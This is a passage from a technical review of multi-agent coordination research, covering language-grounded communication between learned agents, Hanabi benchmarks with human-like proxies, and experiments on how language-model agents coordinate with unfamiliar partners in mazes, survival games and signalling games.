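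The evidence that tying messages to English helped is weak. The mixed teams with LangGround were faster than those with ungrounded messages in both predator-prey tasks but slower in search and rescue. Each team played only 24 episodes, and results varied so much between them that chance could explain all three differences. The advantage over silent agents is clearer, at least in the last two tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that in the harder task, training optimized the messages more for finishing quickly and less for being understood.

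The language-model teammate, though unfamiliar, was also easy to communicate with because agents of the same kind had written the reference messages. Even so, the mixed teams took longer in every task than teams of only language-model agents.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could describe situations they hadn't seen in training, by placing the prey in four locations that had been left out. The agents' messages had cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.82 with the correct English ones. But a message can have high similarity and still give a teammate the wrong location. In one published example, the prey was at (1,1), but the English sentence closest to the agent's message put it at (1,0). In a larger grid, when the share of situations with English examples was cut from 75% to 25%, similarity in the situations without examples fell from 0.67 to 0.19.

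### Successors to LangGround

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to communicate in words. Their method, LAMARL, teaches each agent to describe what it sees in a tiny language, with phrases such as "Prey North", and to understand the same phrases from others. A hand-written program supplies the correct descriptions during training.

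They then built four-agent teams for a predator-prey task, drawing agents from up to four separate training runs, and tested each mixture for 25,000 episodes. Mixing runs clearly reduced the success of agents with invented codes, and it hurt agents trained with a method based on LangGround about as much. The success of LAMARL agents fell only moderately and was the highest for every mixture.

One likely reason is that two vectors can both be close to the English reference and still differ enough to confuse a receiver, whereas words are either the same or different. The comparison was not a full test of LangGround because it used vectors of only four numbers instead of 256. Unlike LangGround, LAMARL requires someone to decide in advance what is worth communicating in each task and write the program that generates the messages.

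Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, keep LangGround's English references but compress each message into discrete symbols. Their method, GLC, also trains agents to send similar messages when they are in the same episode at about the same time. A GLC message takes 32 bits, compared with 8,192 for LangGround.

In the same three tasks, again with one language-model teammate and 24 episodes, mixed teams with GLC took 7.9, 14.2 and 18.7 steps. Du and colleagues report 8.5, 15.5 and 23.2 for LangGround. GLC was faster in all three tasks, but the results vary enough that each difference could be due to chance. Teams of three language-model agents were even faster, at 6.8, 11.5 and 16.0 steps.

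A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another approach, which focuses on understanding messages. A network first learns to compress a wide variety of teammate messages written by a language model. An agent then trains with the compressed versions as input. The agent coped well with messages it had not seen in training.

### Hanabi with human-like partners

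Testing an agent with people is expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built four "human proxies" for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Two play two-player Hanabi, and two play the three-player game. *JaxAHT* refers its users to these proxies instead of supplying its own.

Dizdarević and colleagues trained the proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. All the players followed the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players learn gradually and combine in different ways. The researchers first trained networks to imitate the players. These networks learned the conventions but were fragile. When they played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. The researchers then improved the networks with reinforcement learning, penalising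 them for departing from the imitated behaviour. The final proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

The proxies also remained fairly human-like. The two-player proxies' most likely action matched the human player's 63% of the time, only three to eight percentage points less often than the original imitators' did. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played.

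Entrants to the challenge receive only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little data. They can't download the proxies. Instead, they register an experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games through a website, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test partners. An optional second part asks the agent to predict human actions.

The table shows the first results, with the mean score followed by the median. "Self-play" is ordinary training, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. FCP, described earlier, trains an agent with partners of varying skill.

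| Agent | Human data used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 / 22 | – |
| Best response to an imitator | Released games | 19.4 / 20 | 11.9 / 12 |
| FCP | None | 14.0 / 16 | 11.6 / 6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 / 19 | 12.9 / 18 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Released games | 12.8 / 15 | 14.0 / 16 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 / 14 | 6.3 / 0 |
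| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Description only | 9.9 / 0 | 14.6 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.4 / 0 | 14.4 / 18 |
| Imitation only | Released games | 2.1 / 0 | 3.3 / 0 |
| Human proxies with each other | All games | 22.8 / 23 | 20.9 / 21 |

Off-Belief Learning scored within two points of the proxies without training on any human games. Starting from literal meanings evidently produces play that fits well with human conventions, at least with two players; the researchers had no trained three-player version to test.

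Other-Play's median was five points higher than its mean, which suggests that it often played well but sometimes lost all its lives. One would expect this from an agent that avoids arbitrary colour conventions but may still misread its partner in other ways.

More human data would help. The best response to an imitator raised its score from 19.4 to 22.6 with two players, and from 11.9 to 18.8 with three, when the imitator had learned from the full collection of games. Predicting people well was not enough to score well. Among the two-player entrants that attempted the prediction task, the pure imitator predicted human actions best but had the lowest score. The best response to an imitator came second despite predicting them very poorly.

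DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, scored highest of the entrants in three-player games. But it played only 100 games and led the next agent by 0.6 points.

A high score with the proxies doesn't prove that an agent can play with people, because all four proxies learned from one community with an unusually detailed set of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say that games with real players are still needed to validate the proxies. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an earlier test with real players who were strangers to each other. Two AI agents trained on human games, one of them a best response to an imitator, outscored human experts with over 500 hours of experience. The agents had random usernames and paused before moving so their partners couldn't easily recognise them. The experts may have been at a disadvantage,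 because advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their conventions together after each game.

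## How well do language-model agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners?

Two language-model agents can communicate as soon as they meet because both can already use English, whereas an agent whose partner uses an invented code must first work out what the code means. But language-model agents may still plan differently, use different notation or make different mistakes.

In one example from *The Collaboration Gap*, two copies of Grok 3 discussed a maze. One gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the other used (column, row). The mismatch wasn't immediately clear because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either notation.

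Earlier systems reduced such problems by fixing what agents tell each other. In *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a robot joins a mixed team of robots that may already be partway through tidying a house. The newcomer broadcasts its state and capabilities, such as its height, battery life and the heaviest object it can lift, and its teammates reply with theirs. A language model then suggests several sub-tasks, ranks them and checks them in order against the teammates' messages until it finds a feasible one. The newcomer doesn't have to infer what its teammates can do, but those teammates must all send the expected messages.

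### A maze split between two agents

*The Collaboration Gap* tested agents without an agreed format. Each maze was a six-by-six grid with walls on about 30% of its squares and a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average. Each agent received a text map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and say a set phrase when they finished, but could otherwise write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted their route from the conversation so a program could check it.

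The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the remaining distance from the last valid position. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score 0.75.

The researchers tested 32 models, the newest from 2025, under three conditions: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. Half the models were almost perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and nearly all did worse when paired with a copy. The table shows results for some of the same-model pairs.

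| Model | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, so a failure to understand mazes doesn't fully explain its 1% score when paired. However, the drop may not be entirely due to collaboration. A model working alone could review its route before submitting it, whereas a move in the paired version took effect as soon as both agents agreed. The grading also lowered some scores. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grader counted as failure even though the rules did not clearly forbid it.

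### The effect of speaking first

When two different models were paired, the score often depended on which one started the conversation. Below, the "stronger" model is the one that scored higher when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Scores with own copy | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 and 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
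| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.90 and 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 0.86 and 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 and 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.86 and 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Pairs usually did better when the stronger model spoke first. The last row is an exception, as GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 solved 54% of mazes when GPT-4.1 spoke first and 36% when GPT-5 mini did. Although the stronger model could veto any bad move, most mixed pairs scored lower than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini even scored lower together (about 0.3) than either did with a copy of itself (0.36 and 0.39, respectively).

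The opening message often sets the notation. In the published examples, o3 opened by defining its coordinates, stating its position and asking for the missing squares, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map's symbols meant. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a little way ahead.

The researchers tested this explanation by replacing a model partway through. When o3 wrote the opening message and a weaker model then replaced it, the weaker pair's score rose substantially. o3 had seen only its own half of the map at that point, so it could not have given away the whole solution. When two weak models began and o3 replaced one of them later, o3 helped less the longer the two had been talking.

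Transcripts from 53 pairings fit this explanation. Pairs that agreed on the start and goal and combined their maps tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), and planning several moves ahead helped only if they had done some of this first. This evidence is weaker than the replacement test because a more capable model may be better at both sharing maps and finding routes.

### Harder tests with 2026 models

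GPT-5 had almost solved the six-by-six mazes and lost little performance on the ten-by-ten ones, so testing newer models requires a harder benchmark. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which teams explore, craft tools, trade and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to start something and another to finish it shortly afterward. ALEM scores these coordination tasks separately from the rest of the game.

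On the hardest setting, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 17.5% of the possible coordination reward and 13.8% of the reward for other tasks. GPT-5.4 earned nearly as much for the other tasks (11.8%) but only 4.2% for coordination, so skill at the basic game doesn't guarantee coordination. Gemini scored about the same on coordination as the best agents trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. A team of three of the researchers reached 22.1% of the total reward after only 455 of the game's 10,000 steps, compared with Gemini's 15.4%.

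These were teams of identical models. In initial experiments, agents in mixed teams earned more from the basic tasks than agents in same-model teams, but less from coordination. This may be because different models contribute different skills but are less likely to form compatible plans.

Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Agents also need information about which jobs require cooperation. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when also given ALEM's coordination rules and cues during play. A low coordination score can therefore reflect missing information about the task as well as difficulty working with others.

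### When partners cannot talk

Agents that share a language but can't talk to each other may still choose clashing conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light, leave it off, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns the pair 10, a wrong one loses 10, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

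If Alice and Bob interpret the light the same way with probability q, using it earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average. Removing the wall always allows a correct guess, for a net reward of 5, so the light is better only if q is above 0.75. With two equally natural codes, q is 0.5 and the light earns 0 on average.

Agents from different developers nevertheless often used the light, and their average reward fell well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Each had described its choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini was consistent enough to succeed when paired with itself, but other models lacked a stable convention even when paired with themselves. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which it removed the wall as Alice fell from about 75% to 5%. It turned the light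 on for both animals, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal it was.

More capable models weren't reliably better at removing the wall. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed it. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they used more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They tested more than 20 models in games where players can coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The models often matched or outperformed people. The two findings are compatible because neither code in Cat & Dog clearly stands out.

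Coordination can also fail when there are too many focal points. In another game by Hayler and colleagues, one lever paid slightly more than the others, while a different lever had a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, whereas all six written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow.

Hayler and colleagues gave both agents a plain-English instruction, similar to Other-Play, to avoid any signal or role that they could swap for an equally good one. The agents then consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. The instruction also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played. Like Other-Play, it works only if both partners' developers adopt it in advance.

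### Writing hypotheses about a partner

A language model can also learn about a partner by watching it. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that writes its own guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and tests them against what the player does next. The table compares this with HBA, which updates the probabilities of a fixed list of types.

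| Step | HBA | Hypothetical Minds |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | The designer lists types before the task | A language model writes hypotheses during play, after seeing the best earlier ones |
| Predict | Each type gives every action a probability | The model predicts one behaviour from each hypothesis |
| Score | Multiply the probabilities of the observed actions | Raise the hypothesis's value after a correct prediction and lower it after a wrong one |
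| Act | Plan with all the types, weighted by the posterior | Plan with the best hypothesis that passes a threshold, or the newest if none does |
| Handle failure | Keep comparing the same types | Write a new hypothesis |

After each prediction, the value V of a hypothesis changes to

V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The threshold is 0.7. If a hypothesis starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then cuts it to 0.23.

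This rule quickly discounts old evidence. Even after a long run of correct predictions, when V is close to 1, a single mistake lowers V to about 0.4 and prompts the agent to reconsider. In the earlier example of a teammate that switched type after ten moves, Bayes' rule took ten more moves to return to even odds.

But the rule can reject a correct hypothesis about a partner that acts partly at random. In the junction example, a type L teammate goes left 80% of the time. An agent that always predicts "left" would be right four times in five, so V would average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and repeatedly fall below the threshold. Bayes' rule avoids this because type L includes some moves to the right.

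Cross and colleagues tested the agent, based on GPT-4, in a divided kitchen with three kinds of partner. PlanReAct used the same language model and planned similarly, but did not write or test hypotheses. The table shows average rewards over five episodes, with standard errors.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 ± 35 | 403 ± 70 |
| Semi-skilled | 499 ± 78 | 456 ± 56 |
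| Unhelpful | 427 ± 43 | 293 ± 37 |

The comparison suggests that hypotheses help even without conversation, although the difference with the semi-skilled partner could be due to chance. Hypothetical Minds also used more computation, so some of its advantage may come from extra reasoning rather than better knowledge of the partner. With the default settings, it called the language model eight times per round of reasoning about a partner until a hypothesis passed the threshold, and twice per round afterwards.

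In a more detailed ablation, scoring and refining the hypotheses both improved results. But the researchers ran it in a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors, so it doesn't show which part mattered in the kitchen task.

An agent can also reason about its partner's reasoning, but this can cause coordination to fail. Suppose two cooks have both just carried onions, and each expects the other to do so again. Both will then fetch plates and clash again. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinated worse when their depths of reasoning were mismatched, and introduced an agent that adjusts its depth to its partner during play.

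### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) returned to a fixed list, in this case of hand-specified skills such as chopping or plating. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which skill its partner is using, and a language model chooses the agent's own skill. If the agent has a confident, stable estimate of its partner's skill and the partner does something that doesn't fit it, the agent interrupts its current skill and plans again.

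ProAgent, a language-model planner, does not revise its beliefs about its partner the way the new agent does. In an open kitchen, the two methods identified the partner's skill almost equally often, 79% and 78% of the time. But ProAgent more often failed to act on a correct estimate. It chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of the decisions where its estimate was correct, compared with 20% for the new agent.

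An ablation separated describing a belief in the language model's prompt from using the same belief to trigger replanning. The table shows average rewards with unfamiliar partners that preferred different jobs.

| Kitchen and partners' preference | Neither | Prompt only | Replanning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,405 | 1,533 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
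| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,015 | 1,110 | 1,325 | 1,420 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

Triggering replanning usually helped more than adding the belief to the prompt, but rewards varied widely between episodes, and in the last row the agent did best with neither. In the first setting, frequent replanning worked nearly as well as the trigger. An agent that had the belief in its prompt and replanned every ten steps earned 1,490, compared with 1,533 for the full method. It replanned 43 times per episode and the full method only twice, so the trigger mainly saved computation there.

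Goel and colleagues also retested Hypothetical Minds. It earned more than ProAgent with all three groups of partners in the ring-shaped kitchen but less with all three in the open kitchen, so the clear advantage in the original kitchen did not carry over.

Neither study let the agents talk, so their results reflect what agents can learn from actions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, agents had to exchange information in conversation, while ALEM let them both talk and watch each other. None of these studies tested partner prediction with and without conversation in the same task, so they don't show how much prediction still helps once agents can ask each other questions.

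General task skill is also hard to separate from coordination. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 in every environment where Cross and colleagues compared them, but its advantage could come from better hypotheses, better planning or better cooking. In Goel and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 changed rewards little, and agents trained by reinforcement learning still outperformed the language-model agents in most settings. In a kitchen that forced partners to cooperate, every language-model agent averaged a reward of 45 or less, whichever method it used to model its partner.
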